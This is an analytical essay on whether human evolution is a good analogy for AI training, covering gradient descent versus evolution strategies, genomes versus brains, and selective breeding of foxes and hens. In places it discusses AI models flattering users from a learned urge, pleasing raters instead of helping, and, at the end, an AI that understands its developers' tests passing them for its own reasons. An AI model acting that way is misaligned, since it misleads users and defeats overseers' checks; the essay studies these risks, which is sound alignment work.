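Cannell compared humans mainly with apes and other mammals. Tailcalled looked at all of life and found that the top-ranked organisms depend on the measure. *Pelagibacter communis*, a marine bacterium, ranks first by number, with about 10²⁸ cells. Plants, particularly trees, make up most of the biomass, the total mass of living matter. Tailcalled ranked algae and grasses first by energy flow.

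*The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018), which combines hundreds of studies, is the best source for comparing these groups. It measures biomass by carbon content so that watery and dry organisms are comparable. Most of the figures below come from it, while the number of trees and the mass of wood come from *The Woody Planet*. Primary production is the growth of new living matter using sunlight, and it supplies the energy for nearly all other life.

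| Group | Individuals | Carbon, billion tonnes | Share of primary production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 8 billion | 0.06 | None |
| Livestock | About 10¹⁰ | 0.1 | None |
| Wild mammals | No estimate | 0.007 | None |
| Fish | About 10¹⁵ | 0.7 | None |
| Nematodes (roundworms) | About 10²¹ | 0.02 | None |
| *Pelagibacter communis* | About 10²⁸ | At most about 0.1 | None |
| Trees | About 3 × 10¹² | About 315 in wood alone | Part of the land's half |
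| Algae and other marine producers | No estimate | About 1 | About half |

*Pelagibacter* outnumbers humans by about 18 orders of magnitude, but a rough calculation suggests the two may have about the same total mass. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that some 10²⁹ marine bacteria contain about 1.3 billion tonnes of carbon. At that average, 10²⁸ *Pelagibacter* cells would contain 0.13 billion tonnes, though they probably contain less because they are unusually small.

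The energy comparison reverses the ranking by mass. Marine producers contain about 1 billion tonnes of carbon and land plants about 450 billion, yet each group produces about the same amount of new matter each year, so marine producers are about 450 times as productive per gram. Much of a tree is wood that does very little, whereas marine producers can replace themselves within days. These figures support tailcalled's claim about algae but don't show how grasses compare with trees.

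A newer measure, biomass movement, favours humans more. *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* (Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the mass of each group by the distance it travels in a year. Humans score about 40 times as high as all wild land mammals, birds and land arthropods (such as insects) combined, mainly because of cars and motorcycles. Fish still score more than seven times as high as humans, but human transport is so inefficient that people and fish use about the same amount of energy to move.

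Cannell's comparison is stronger when he restricts it to mammals, although he overstated the human share there too. He said humans were almost half of land mammal biomass, but they are about 37%, slightly less than cattle, according to Our World in Data. Among all animals, a single species of Antarctic krill has about as much biomass as humanity.

### Whether humans need to be the winners

Tailcalled thought that arguments about how hard alignment was for evolution depend on humans being evolution's winners in some sense. Otherwise, less intelligent species with simpler behaviour might be a better comparison. This matters for people who expect advanced AI to be a collection of rules of thumb that achieve the intended result without pursuing it as a goal, because such an AI might resemble a tree more than a person.

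Byrnes replied that his Claims A and B, about what a trained system need not want, don't require humans to be evolution's winners. Humans would still be an example of both if there were only a thousand of them. He compared tailcalled's point to hearing someone say that humans don't care about inclusive genetic fitness, and interrupting to say that evolution also made bacteria and trees.

He is right about those claims, but tailcalled had a fair point about predictions. Someone who says that AI will probably turn out like humans has to explain why it won't turn out like krill. Tailcalled suggested that humans might rank highest on a measure of how well a species withstands opponents, but admitted that the idea was unfinished. If humans do rank highest, a system that was better at withstanding opponents could replace them, which is the usual worry about AI.

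Another commenter suggested ranking species by the energy they control, including power stations and engines, which would clearly put humans first. But choosing a measure because humans win on it doesn't explain why they are the right comparison. A better reason, which doesn't depend on numbers, is that humans can plan, learn and understand their own situation, and AI companies are trying to build systems that can do the same. Similar abilities still wouldn't establish that the process that produced humans resembles training.

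### Eight billion people are not eight billion trials

A large population can make the evidence from humans look much stronger than it is. Under Laplace's rule, one observed mismatch raised the expected frequency of mismatch from 1/2 to 2/3. If every living person were a separate trial, and all of them had mismatched motives, the same rule would give

(8,000,000,001) / (8,000,000,002),

which is practically certainty. But people have similar motives largely because they inherited almost the same genome from the same ancestors. If selection had given those ancestors a strong desire for descendants as such, nearly everyone alive might have it.

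Statisticians often describe this with an effective sample size. If any two of n cases have a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, an average over all of them is only as precise as an average over

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent cases. For large n, this is close to 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, 8 billion people are worth about two independent cases, and with a correlation of 0.9 they are worth barely more than one. These correlations are only illustrations, because we can't measure how human motives would vary if evolution ran again. But however many people are born, they can't make up for having only one evolutionary history.

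The same is true of neural networks. Testing one trained CoinRun agent on 10,000 levels measures that agent's behavior very accurately. To find out how often training produces such an agent, researchers have to train many agents separately, preferably from different starting parameters and on different levels.

Whether each human life counts as a separate trial depends on the question. Pope stresses in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that learning starts again with each individual. Separate lives can therefore provide a lot of evidence about how experience shapes people. But people share one basic brain design, so their lives can't show what other designs would learn from the same experience.

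Cannell's argument has the same limit, because the 8 billion people alive today are not 8 billion separate successes for evolution. Even if we count the human species as one success and apply Laplace's rule to success instead of mismatch, the expected success rate is only 2/3. That estimate is generous, because the rule assumes that we could have observed a failure, and if our species had failed, no one would have been around to record it.

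## How selection and gradient descent shape a mind

How much we can learn about AI from human evolution depends heavily on how closely training resembles selection. Everyone agrees that the two processes differ, so the important questions are whether a given difference affects the resulting values and, if so, which of the argument's conclusions it weakens.

### Following a gradient by mutation

Gradient descent calculates which way to change each parameter, whereas natural selection acts on random mutations. But a simple kind of mutation and selection will, on average, move a neural network in the same direction as gradient descent.

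*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) proved this for a single network, with no population. The procedure adds a small random number to every parameter. If the loss doesn't rise, the mutated network replaces the old one. If the loss rises by ΔL, it is accepted only with probability e^(−βΔL), where β sets how strict the test is. For very small mutations, the average movement of the parameters matches gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, where σ is the typical size of a mutation.

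The one-parameter network from earlier shows why. At θ = 1 it has a loss of 16 and a slope of −16. Take β = 0.1 and mutations that add or subtract 0.1 with equal probability. Adding 0.1 lowers the loss to 14.44, so that mutation always survives. Subtracting 0.1 raises the loss to 17.64, and that mutation survives with probability e^(−0.164), or about 0.849. The average movement is

0.5 × 0.1 × (1 − 0.849) ≈ 0.0076.

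Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 × 0.1²/2 = 0.0005 would move θ by 0.0005 × 16 = 0.008. The gap closes as the mutations get smaller. But each mutation moves θ by 0.1 or not at all, so the average movement in the useful direction is tiny compared with the random movement around it.

A commenter replying to CuriousApe11 thought the best biological comparison for gradient descent was a swimming bacterium. *E. coli* tumbles until it faces a random direction, then swims straight. It spends more of its time swimming straight where there is more food, which is enough to get it to the food.

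In simulations, Whitelam and colleagues also found the correspondence with mutations of ordinary size, in both shallow and deep networks. They note that it doesn't extend to more complicated evolutionary methods, such as those that change a network's structure. Natural populations are even more complicated, since animals exchange genes when they mate and a population can split into species that evolve in different directions. The proof therefore shows that selection can approximate gradient descent, but doesn't establish how closely human evolution did.

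### The cost of random directions

Engineers have a more efficient method called evolution strategies. It makes N copies of a network, adds different random numbers to the parameters of each copy, and measures how well each one does. Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017), in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, give the estimate of the gradient as

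(1/Nσ²) Σ vᵢrᵢ,

where vᵢ is the list of random numbers added to copy i, rᵢ is that copy's reward, and Σ adds up the results for all N copies. The original network, or parent, then takes a step in this direction.

For the one-parameter network, let the reward be minus the loss, and make one copy with 0.1 added and another with 0.1 subtracted. The estimate is

(0.1 × (−14.44) + (−0.1) × (−17.64)) / (2 × 0.01) = 16,

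which is exactly the slope of the reward. The method has found the gradient without any calculus. With random perturbations and many parameters, the estimate is only right on average, and a single estimate can be very poor.

The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient measures how well the estimate matches the gradient's direction. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In a high-dimensional space, nearly every direction is almost at right angles to any given direction, so the cosine between a random perturbation of d parameters and the gradient is typically about 1/√d in absolute value.

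Adding copies brings the update closer to the direction of the gradient, but slowly. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) divides each update into a signal along the gradient and noise at right angles to it. If the reward is linear in the model's d parameters and the scores are exact, the noise with N copies is √((d − 1)/N) times as large as the signal, so the cosine between the update and the gradient is 1/√(1 + (d − 1)/N).

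| Parameters | Copies per update | Noise relative to signal | Cosine with the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1 million | 1 million | 1 | 0.7 |
| 7 billion | 30 | About 15,000 | 0.00007 |

Backpropagation, the standard way to calculate a gradient, finds the gradient's exact direction for a batch of data using about as much computation as running the network three times. In a network with a million parameters, a random search needs about a million runs to find a direction whose cosine similarity with the gradient is 0.7. This difference in computation is the usual reason for thinking that gradient descent and selection have little in common in practice.

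Zhang and colleagues tested how much the inaccuracy matters, using a network with 3.27 million parameters that learned to recognise handwritten digits. With 10,000 copies per update, the estimates had an average correlation of 3.9% with the true gradient, slightly below the formula's 5.5%. After 2,000 updates the network still recognised 96.99% of the test digits, compared with 98.69% for gradient descent. Ordinary gradient descent is also imprecise, because it uses a small batch of examples at a time. The exact gradients for two random batches had a correlation of only 39%.

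The researchers then added random noise to ordinary gradient descent until its updates were as inaccurate as the evolution strategy's. The two learning curves were almost identical, even in their small fluctuations. In this experiment, the evolution strategy behaved like gradient descent with noise, but it needed 10,000 evaluations for each update.

### Fine-tuning with thirty copies

By the same arithmetic, a language model with billions of parameters should be out of reach. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, found otherwise. They used 30 copies per update to fine-tune every parameter of models with up to 8 billion, where earlier work had used 10,000 copies or more on models of a few million parameters at most. (Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already been through pre-training.)

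The main test was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. The evolution strategy raised the score of a model with 7 billion parameters from 31.2% correct to 66.8%. The standard reinforcement learning methods, which use gradients, raised it to between 52.8% and 55.1%. The evolution strategy also outperformed them on the other six models.

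Dailey and colleagues also found that for long stretches of training, all 30 copies did worse than their parent, yet the parent kept improving. The method still works because it compares the copies only with each other. If the parent scores 80 and two copies score 61 and 57, both perturbations did damage, but the first did less. The update moves the parent towards the first copy and away from the second. With the researchers' settings, each update is only about one-eleventh as long as a perturbation.

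A natural population can't do this, because the mutated offspring are the next generation. If every offspring were worse than its parent, selection would limit the decline, but no undamaged parent would remain to take a smaller step. Zhang and colleagues also point out that nature doesn't combine hundreds or thousands of individuals at once to produce a new one. Evolution strategies share random variation and scoring with natural selection, but their averaging step makes them closer to gradient descent.

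The noise is less of a problem than the table suggests, because most of the movement it causes is harmless. Dailey and colleagues approximate the expected improvement from one update as

αG − α²C/(2N).

Here α is the step size, G is the gain from moving along the gradient (after allowing for unreliable scores), and C is the total curvature, which measures how quickly the reward falls off as the parameters move in random directions. Suppose αG is 1 and α²C/2 is 6. Then the expected change is −5 with one copy, 0 with six, 0.8 with 30 and 0.98 with 300. Once the noise is small, adding more copies helps very little. In the researchers' experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains levelled off at about 30 copies, even though the update still moved about 15,000 times as far in irrelevant directions as in the useful one.

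A capable model may need even fewer than 30 copies per update. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) improved models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters with only two copies per update, after they stopped rescaling the rewards. The usual rescaling subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the spread. With two copies, this turns any two different rewards into +1 and −1, so a difference of one lucky answer counts as much as a large one. Cho and Han don't claim that two copies are enough in general.

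### Where the easy improvements come from

These experiments start from a model that gradient descent has already trained on an enormous amount of text, so they don't show that random mutation is almost as good as gradient descent at training a model from scratch.

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random numbers to the parameters of trained models and counted how often performance improved. Improvements were extremely rare in small models and became steadily more common as models grew from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. For large models, trying 5,000 random changes, keeping the best 50 resulting models, and letting those vote on each answer mostly matched standard fine-tuning methods. Some of the gains came from better formatting of answers rather than better reasoning, which Gan and Isola acknowledge was also true of some of the methods they compared it with.

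A much smaller experiment by Gan and Isola suggests why. They trained a simple network to continue curves, then looked for nearby networks that could continue a particular straight line. They found no good ones near an untrained network, but many near one trained on a mixture of waves, lines and other shapes. Variety in the earlier training seems to have made many different abilities reachable through small changes to the network.

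Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found a related pattern in older models. They fine-tuned the models by adjusting a small number of settings that controlled all the parameters together, and this worked about as well as adjusting every parameter freely. If only a few directions matter, a search can succeed even if it is very noisy in all the others.

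Evolution strategies can train a language model from scratch, but doing so takes a lot of computation. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) pre-trained a small language model using between 2 and 1,048,576 copies per update, and concluded that pre-training needs large populations. They also proved that, under fairly mild conditions, the average update converges to the gradient as the number of parameters grows, provided the perturbations shrink fast enough. Small populations can sometimes train a small network from a random start. Dailey and colleagues used 16 copies to train a 60,000-parameter network to recognise digits, a far easier task than learning a language.

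Gradient descent is much more efficient than selection at building a mind, but it loses most of that advantage when adjusting one that is already capable. Human evolution had to build a mind, so noise is one possible reason selection never produced better motives. If so, humans resemble an undertrained network, and a more precise process might produce better ones.

### Equal scores and different side effects

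Two training methods can also reach the same score but produce different models. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) compared evolution strategies with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which a model answers the same question several times and gradient descent makes the better answers more likely. Both methods score each attempt relative to the average of its group, but GRPO varies the answers, while evolution strategies vary the model's parameters.

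The evolution strategy and GRPO reached similar accuracy on four tasks, but their changes to the parameters were almost at right angles. After all four tasks, the evolution strategy had moved the parameters about 94 times as far as GRPO. Its score on a separate test of general knowledge fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while GRPO's rose to 78.3%. But on a test of following instructions, the evolution strategy gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) also reports that fine-tuning with evolution strategies makes models forget earlier abilities.

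These studies bear only indirectly on the evolution analogy, because none of them measured the models' goals. But the score didn't determine what happened to abilities it didn't measure, which depended partly on how each method searched. Someone who argues from humans to AI therefore can't assume that two processes with the same criterion will have the same side effects.

Selection and gradient descent find improvements in different ways, but this has little effect on the argument's weaker conclusions, such as that training on X need not produce a desire for X. The difference weakens the claim that a mismatch between training goal and learned values is the likely default for AI only to the extent that the human mismatch came from a noisy or unfinished search. It gives no reason to think that an exact gradient favours the intended goal over a proxy that scores equally well.

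### A genome is not a brain

A more important difference is that gradient descent changes the parameters of the network that people will use, while selection changes genomes, which build brains that then learn for decades.

The human genome has about 3.1 billion positions, each with one of four letters. At two bits per letter, it can hold about 0.8 gigabytes. An adult brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. Recording even one bit about each would take 12.5 terabytes, about 16,000 times as much as the genome can hold, and the genome also has to describe the rest of the body. Since the genome can't list the strength of every connection, it must contain instructions for growing a brain and for changing that brain in response to experience.

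Quintin Pope and Steven Byrnes use this division of labour to argue that the genome corresponds to what engineers write before training starts, and the adult brain corresponds to the trained network. In his reply to CuriousApe11, Byrnes counts the brain's reward function as part of what evolution designs. On this view, selection supplied taste receptors and a reward for sweetness, but not a liking for ice cream, which a person learns by trying it.

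*The Evolution Argument Sucks* concludes that human evolution might show we would fail to give an AI a particular goal if we could choose only its architecture and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), "but nobody is trying to do this". Developers adjust the network itself. Even if no genome could reliably produce people who care about fitness above all else, some arrangement of a human brain may care about it that much, and training searches over the equivalent of brains.

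The size of the genome doesn't establish all of this, because an aim can take little information to specify even if a brain takes a lot. The genome's 0.8 gigabytes is plenty of room for a few aims. The harder problem is connecting an aim to the right part of a brain. Every healthy human body has sweet receptors in predictable places, so genes can connect them to a reward. But each person learns the idea of a descendant, and its physical form in the brain depends on that person's experience, so there is no fixed place for genes to connect a reward to.

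*The Evolution Argument Sucks* says genes cannot specify an organism that will reliably want a highly abstract goal as an adult in any environment. That seems too strong, because genes can direct strong feelings at something a person has to learn about. No gene describes a parent's particular child, but parents love that child because inherited responses to things like a baby's face and cry become attached to whichever child is there. This method depends on cues that are easy to detect, so it can fail, as when a parent loves a baby who was swapped at the hospital.

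People also disagree about how much learning within a lifetime explains. Byrnes notes that Steven Pinker, Tooby and Cosmides give it a smaller role than he does. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to them than to him, and that this accounts for some of the disagreement about the analogy. If genes specify human motives in some detail, selection acted fairly directly on those motives, and the comparison with training is closer than Pope and Byrnes believe. If genes instead specify a few rewards and a powerful learning rule, selection shaped what adults pursue very indirectly.

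The right comparison may also depend on the AI. According to another answer to CuriousApe11, future systems might do a lot of meta-learning, or learning how to learn. Evolution is a better analogy for such systems, because gradient descent produces parameters that then govern further learning, much as a genome does. Language models already do some of this when they pick up a new task from examples in a conversation. The more an AI learns after training, the less directly its developers shape the resulting mind.

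### Both processes see only results

Defenders of the analogy can accept all of this and still say that it leaves out the main similarity. Selection keeps a genome because of what the resulting animal does, and gradient descent changes a parameter because of what the resulting network does. Neither process directly tests whether the motive behind the behavior is the right one. As a commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* pointed out, you can't tell from a low loss how the system achieves it.

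The two-parameter network from earlier supports this reply. Gradient descent could adjust both parameters directly, but the loss depended only on their sum, so the network ended up relying equally on the intended quantity and a stand-in. In a large language model, developers also don't know which of the billions of parameters are responsible for a given aim.

Direct access does help once the two aims lead to different behaviour in training. Suppose a developer adds one example to that network's training data in which the stand-in is absent and the correct output is 6. The network gives 3, so its loss on that example is 9, and gradient descent starts shifting weight towards the right quantity. Selection can make a comparable correction only through genes that happen to alter what a whole brain learns, and those changes may disturb many other things the brain does. Reinforcement learning from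 human feedback is somewhat less direct, because a second network stands between people's judgements and the model, but its updates still apply to the network that produced the behaviour.

What each process changes therefore matters more than how it finds an improvement. This difference leaves the weak conclusions intact, because a process that depends only on results can still produce a system with some other goal. It considerably weakens the claim that mismatch is the likely default, insofar as that claim rests on humans. Some of the human mismatch probably exists because a genome is a poor tool for installing an abstract goal, and developers aren't limited to that tool. The difference also weakens the catastrophic conclusion where it relies on human evolution as a precedent, but not where it relies on the general argument about low loss, which doesn't depend on genomes.

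### Squirrels and taste buds

Yudkowsky and Soares offer a different explanation of why humans ended up with so many motives. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they ask why squirrels hoard nuts. A squirrel could in principle store nuts because it wants to spread its genes and knows it must survive a winter with little food to mate in spring. That plan requires a brain that understands winter, eating, mating and how they are connected. The ancestors of squirrels had to survive winters long before any of them had such a brain. Those with a slight urge to hide nuts survived a little more often, and the urge spread.

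The resulting drive works without the animal understanding its purpose, and it has obvious flaws. According to the supplement, a handful of studies suggest that squirrels fail to recover more than 70% of the nuts they hide, mostly because they seem to forget where they put them. Beavers plug holes in response to the sound of running water and ignore leaks they can see but not hear. An animal that understood the purpose of these behaviours would do better at both.

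Human tastes have a similar history. Our ancestors would have benefited from enjoying food in proportion to its nutritional value, using everything they knew about it. But they had to eat before they could know anything about nutrition, and it was much easier for selection to connect certain sensations, such as sweetness, to a reward system that already existed. People therefore inherited a liking for sweetness as a proxy for nutrition, which was itself a proxy for fitness.

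Yudkowsky and Soares expect gradient descent to work the same way. It strengthens whatever immediately improves a model's behaviour, and a simple impulse is often easier to strengthen than a plan that depends on understanding. They think this probably partly explains why chatbots flatter people. A model that wanted to improve a user's life would give praise only when it would help, but a model with a basic urge to flatter would continue even when the user was losing touch with reality.

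Flattery is only partly a parallel, because people often rewarded models for it, whereas selection never rewarded squirrels for forgetting where they had put their nuts. Flattery is therefore at least as much a fault in the training objective as an example of inner misalignment.

### Concepts that come before motives

Squirrels and early humans needed motives before they could have the relevant concepts, and no animal could explain inclusive fitness while selection was shaping its motives. A language model gets the concepts first. It learns to predict text, much of which is about what helps people, what harms them and what they think about it. When developers later train the model to act as an assistant, it can already explain in detail why a false reassurance might hurt someone.

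This could matter a great deal, because gradient descent tends to make use of whatever is already there. The two-parameter network relied equally on the intended quantity and its stand-in because both signals reached it at the same strength. Suppose instead that the intended signal is *a* times as strong as the stand-in. Starting from zero, gradient descent raises the weight on the stronger signal faster, and each unit of that weight also contributes more to the output. The share of the output that ends up depending on the intended signal is

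a² / (1 + a²).

| Strength of the intended signal, relative to the stand-in | Share of the output that depends on it | Output after the stand-in disappears (correct answer: 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 50% | 3 |
| 3 | 90% | 5.4 |

All three networks fit the training data perfectly. An ancestral squirrel is like an extreme version of the first row. It has no signal for "descendants", so selection can use only the stand-ins. A language model with a clear concept of human welfare might be closer to the third row.

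Work on fine-tuning gives this idea some support. Gan and Isola found many specialised abilities close to the starting weights of large models, and Aghajanyan and colleagues found that adjusting a few directions was often enough to fine-tune a model. In Hoy and colleagues' experiments, about 88% of the parameters barely changed under GRPO. These results suggest that later training mostly brings out and strengthens what a model already contains. But the experiments concern tasks such as arithmetic and chemistry, and turning a concept of welfare into a motive might be harder.

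Pre-training also teaches a model stand-ins that compete with the intended value. A model that has learned what is good for people has also learned what pleases them, what sounds caring and what a rater would approve of. The result in the small network depends on how strong the intended signal is relative to its stand-in, and more pre-training strengthens both. Yudkowsky and Soares make the related point that training data doesn't clearly distinguish doing what is helpful from doing what makes people say it was helpful. Even an AI with only long-term plans and no simple impulses could fit the data with either aim.

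### Knowing, caring and grandchildren

A language model could understand welfare without caring about it, just as people can know about inclusive fitness without caring about it. But as we saw with Byrnes's Claim B, people learned about inclusive fitness too late for the human case to be much of a precedent. A language model has its concept of welfare while training is still changing its behaviour.

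Grandchildren are a better test, because people understood what a grandchild was long before anyone had heard of genes, and the number of surviving grandchildren is a good measure of fitness. If selection failed to give people the right goal only because they had no concept of it, we might expect everyone to plan their lives around having as many grandchildren as possible.

People don't seem to want as many descendants as possible. One LessWrong commenter who made this argument preferred the thought of a couple of grandchildren to having none, but 100 seemed worse than a couple, partly because of the loss of peace and quiet. The commenter had several motives to do with children, such as enjoying the way they get over a confusion, but in daily life these mattered less than comfort, curiosity and wanting to read books. Replacing all these motives with a simple wish for more grandchildren would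 surely raise a person's fitness today, and the commenter thought it probably would have in ancestral conditions too.

The argument doesn't depend on the commenter being typical. One person's introspection isn't much evidence about humanity, and many people long for grandchildren, but few long for as many as possible.

It is less clear why selection didn't produce such a wish, and the commenter suggested several possibilities:

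- Planning that far ahead takes time and effort that ancestral humans may have needed for other things.
- They may not have been good enough at it. Someone who tried to work out which friendships would lead to more grandchildren might have done worse than someone who simply liked having friends.
- Selection works by modifying what already exists, and older drives were already doing much of the job.
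- There may be no small genetic change that strengthens this particular wish, because the route from genes to thoughts is so indirect.

The first of these possibilities could apply to AI models, which also have limited time to think. The second should matter less as models get better at planning. The third is also plausible for neural networks, since training often seems to adapt machinery that was useful earlier. The fourth is much weaker for them, because far fewer steps separate a network's parameters from its concepts than separate a genome from an adult's thoughts.

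Grandchildren may be a poor test after all. If women were already having as many children as their bodies allowed, a wish for more grandchildren, like a wish for more children, would have added little to fitness. Some ancestors surely cared more about grandchildren than others did, but nobody knows whether this difference was heritable or whether it increased fitness.

So the grandchildren reply refutes the idea that having a concept is enough to make it a goal. It doesn't show that a missing concept was unimportant in the human case, because several other obstacles were also present. Some of those obstacles are much smaller in a neural network.

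The availability of concepts doesn't affect the conclusion that training on X *need not* produce a desire for X. It limits the further conclusion that this holds even for a learner that understands X, because humans gained that understanding only after their drives had evolved. The claim that mismatch is the likely default is weakened more, since Yudkowsky and Soares's explanation of the human mismatch depends on drives coming before understanding. To apply the claim to language models, they need another reason to think that training will produce desire for a proxy when the intended concept is already available. One such reason is that the training data is ambiguous between helping people and pleasing them, a problem that would be just as serious without the evidence from evolution.

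## Selective breeding and learning within a lifetime

Many critics of the evolution analogy think other biological processes resemble AI training more closely than natural selection does. They usually suggest selective breeding, in which people decide which animals breed, or learning within a lifetime, in which the brain's reward system shapes what a person comes to want.

### Breeding for friendliness

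Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who shares many of Yudkowsky's worries, proposed the breeding comparison in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to the MIRI list. He called natural selection a relatively weak analogy for training, mainly because people can deliberately shape training. He thinks that if people had actively bred humans for friendliness and for corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction), humans with today's range of abilities would quite likely have both traits. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, he would expect it to fail only at a level "very far beyond current human abilities".

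He gave little argument for this in the post but had explained his reasons in an earlier discussion. He thought that breeding a creature for docility should be much easier than breeding one to care about some precise and complicated goal, and that training an AI to be corrigible was more like breeding for docility. He also expected that developers could use one AI to help oversee the training of another that was only slightly smarter, whereas he thought Yudkowsky and Soares assumed a huge gap in intelligence between the overseer and the AI in training.

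A 2026 post on LessWrong compares AI training to dog breeding. Developers choose the text a model learns from and the tasks it practises, much as breeders choose an animal's surroundings and which animals reproduce. Dogs have smaller adrenal glands than wolves and lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and most breeds rarely attack people unprompted. According to the post, the useful question is whether dogs behave as their breeders wanted, and it is a mistake to ask whether they maximise their fitness.

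This is a fair correction, and it answers part of Sotala's objection that fitness is only a measurement, because a breeder can see whether a dog is friendly. But even the post's author doubts that a superintelligent dog would be safe, since it might replace its owners with better ones who would play with it more.

### The fox experiment

The best-known breeding programme for friendliness began in 1959, when the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev set out to breed tame silver foxes in Novosibirsk. Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment after his death, described it in 1999. The experiment started with 30 males and 100 females from a fur farm. The researchers did not train the foxes. Every month, they offered each pup food while trying to stroke it, and they bred only the tamest animals, usually no more than 5% of the males and about 20% of the females.

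By the sixth generation, some pups were whimpering for attention and licking the researchers, so the team added an "elite" class for them. Elite foxes made up 18% of the tenth generation, 35% of the twentieth and 70% to 80% of the foxes by 1999.

The experiment is also famous for changes that nobody selected for, such as floppy ears and white patches, which many biologists took to be side effects of tameness. In 2020 Kathryn Lord and colleagues disputed this. They traced the foxes' ancestry to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had bred foxes since the late nineteenth century, and pointed to tame and spotted foxes there decades before Belyaev started. By Trut's own figures, floppy ears were only slightly more common in tame foxes (about 230 per 100,000) than in ordinary farm foxes (about 170). White patches on the head increased far more, from 710 to 12,400 per 100,000, but a small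 breeding population can also accumulate such traits by chance.

The criticism means the researchers began with foxes that were already partly tame, but tameness still increased. The foxes support Christiano's view that people can breed for a simple disposition. They don't show that people can breed an animal to care about human welfare, because a fox can enjoy human company without caring what happens to the human. The test measured only how a fox behaved when someone approached.

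### Correlated responses

A change in one trait caused by selection for another is a correlated response. It happens mainly because many genes affect several traits. If a breeder selects for trait X, the expected change in another trait, Y, over one generation is

CR = i × h_X × h_Y × r × σ_Y.

Here i measures how strict the selection is, and is about 1.76 if the top 10% breed. A trait's heritability is the share of its variation that comes from genetic differences that offspring inherit, and h_X and h_Y are the square roots of the heritabilities of X and Y. The genetic correlation, r, measures how far the same genes push both traits in the same direction, and σ_Y is the standard deviation of Y.

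Suppose the heritabilities are 0.36 for X and 0.25 for Y, and r is 0.3. Breeding from the top 10% for X raises X by 0.63 standard deviations per generation and Y by 0.16. If those rates continue for ten generations, Y will rise by about 1.6 standard deviations, even if the breeder never measures it.

A breeder who measures Y can keep its average constant if they choose parents by their score on X − 0.36Y, with both traits measured in standard deviations. If the traits have no shared environmental causes, this slows progress in X by only about 12%. The more serious risk is that the breeder doesn't realise Y needs measuring.

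### Muir's hens

Egg farmers have a particular problem with correlated responses, because a hen can lay more eggs than her neighbours by bullying them. For example, a gene might make its carrier lay 10 extra eggs a year but make each of the other eight hens in the cage lay 5 fewer. If one hen carries the gene, the cage as a whole produces 30 fewer eggs a year. A breeder who picks the best layer in each cage will spread the gene, while one who picks the best cages will tend to remove it.

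William Muir of Purdue University housed hens in caged family groups and kept or rejected each group as a whole. In results he published in 1996, annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the fourth, about the same as for unselected hens living alone. Over the same period, eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237 a year.

The biologist David Sloan Wilson has described a talk in which Muir showed the result of breeding from the best individual egg-layers instead. After six generations, three of the nine hens in one cage had killed the other six. Wilson's account of a slide is weaker evidence than a published trial, but the result is what the arithmetic predicts.

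Selecting groups can go wrong too. In *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, Yudkowsky recounts an experiment in which the biologist Michael Wade repeatedly selected insect populations with few adults. The adults evolved to eat eggs and larvae, especially female larvae, rather than to breed less.

Doomimir, the pessimist in *The Standard Analogy*, uses the hens and the insects to argue that selective breeding is unreliable. Simplicia answers that these results surprise only a breeder who hasn't thought carefully about what the selection favours. The result with the hens partly supports her, since a better criterion solved much of the problem within a few generations. AI developers can also change a faulty criterion, but only if they notice the fault, and some faults may be much less visible than the deaths of hens.

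### MIRI's replies

A critic of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* complained that neither the book's chapter on evolution nor its online supplement answers Christiano. A MIRI staff member replied, stressing that he was giving his own view. His main example was the tiger, which can hide from deer despite its bright orange coat because deer have trouble telling orange from green. Selection made tigers hard for deer to see, but not for people. He expects training to leave AI systems similarly strange wherever developers don't know what to measure.

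He thought the problem would be worse for AI than for dogs. A dog breeder starts with a familiar animal whose main traits are already fixed, but breeders still produced pugs and bulldogs with breathing problems. Nobody knows as much about what is fixed in a neural network.

The critic thought this overstated how unpredictable training is. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions that fit their data, so most of the strange alternatives one can imagine are very unlikely. Developers can also supply billions of examples of the behaviour they want, whereas no breeder could produce a dog that speaks perfect English.

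Another MIRI employee answered that a simple function is not necessarily safe, and that nobody knows what the simplest function fitting a future AI's training data would do. The critic agreed that alignment might still fail. He had objected only to an argument that counted possible networks without considering which ones training favours. He also accepted that once AIs train other AIs on material produced too fast for people to read, people will no longer be able to check the data themselves.

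The tiger example shows that selection can leave surprising traits unchanged, and the hens suggest the same. But the tiger example doesn't show how many dangerous traits developers will fail to measure. The disagreement is mostly about how well people can choose training data, and experience with neural networks is better evidence on that than tigers or dogs.

### Animals that understand the programme

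Animals don't understand the breeding programmes they are part of. A frightened fox pup can't decide to act calm so that researchers will let it breed, but an AI may understand how its developers test it and pass the tests for its own reasons.

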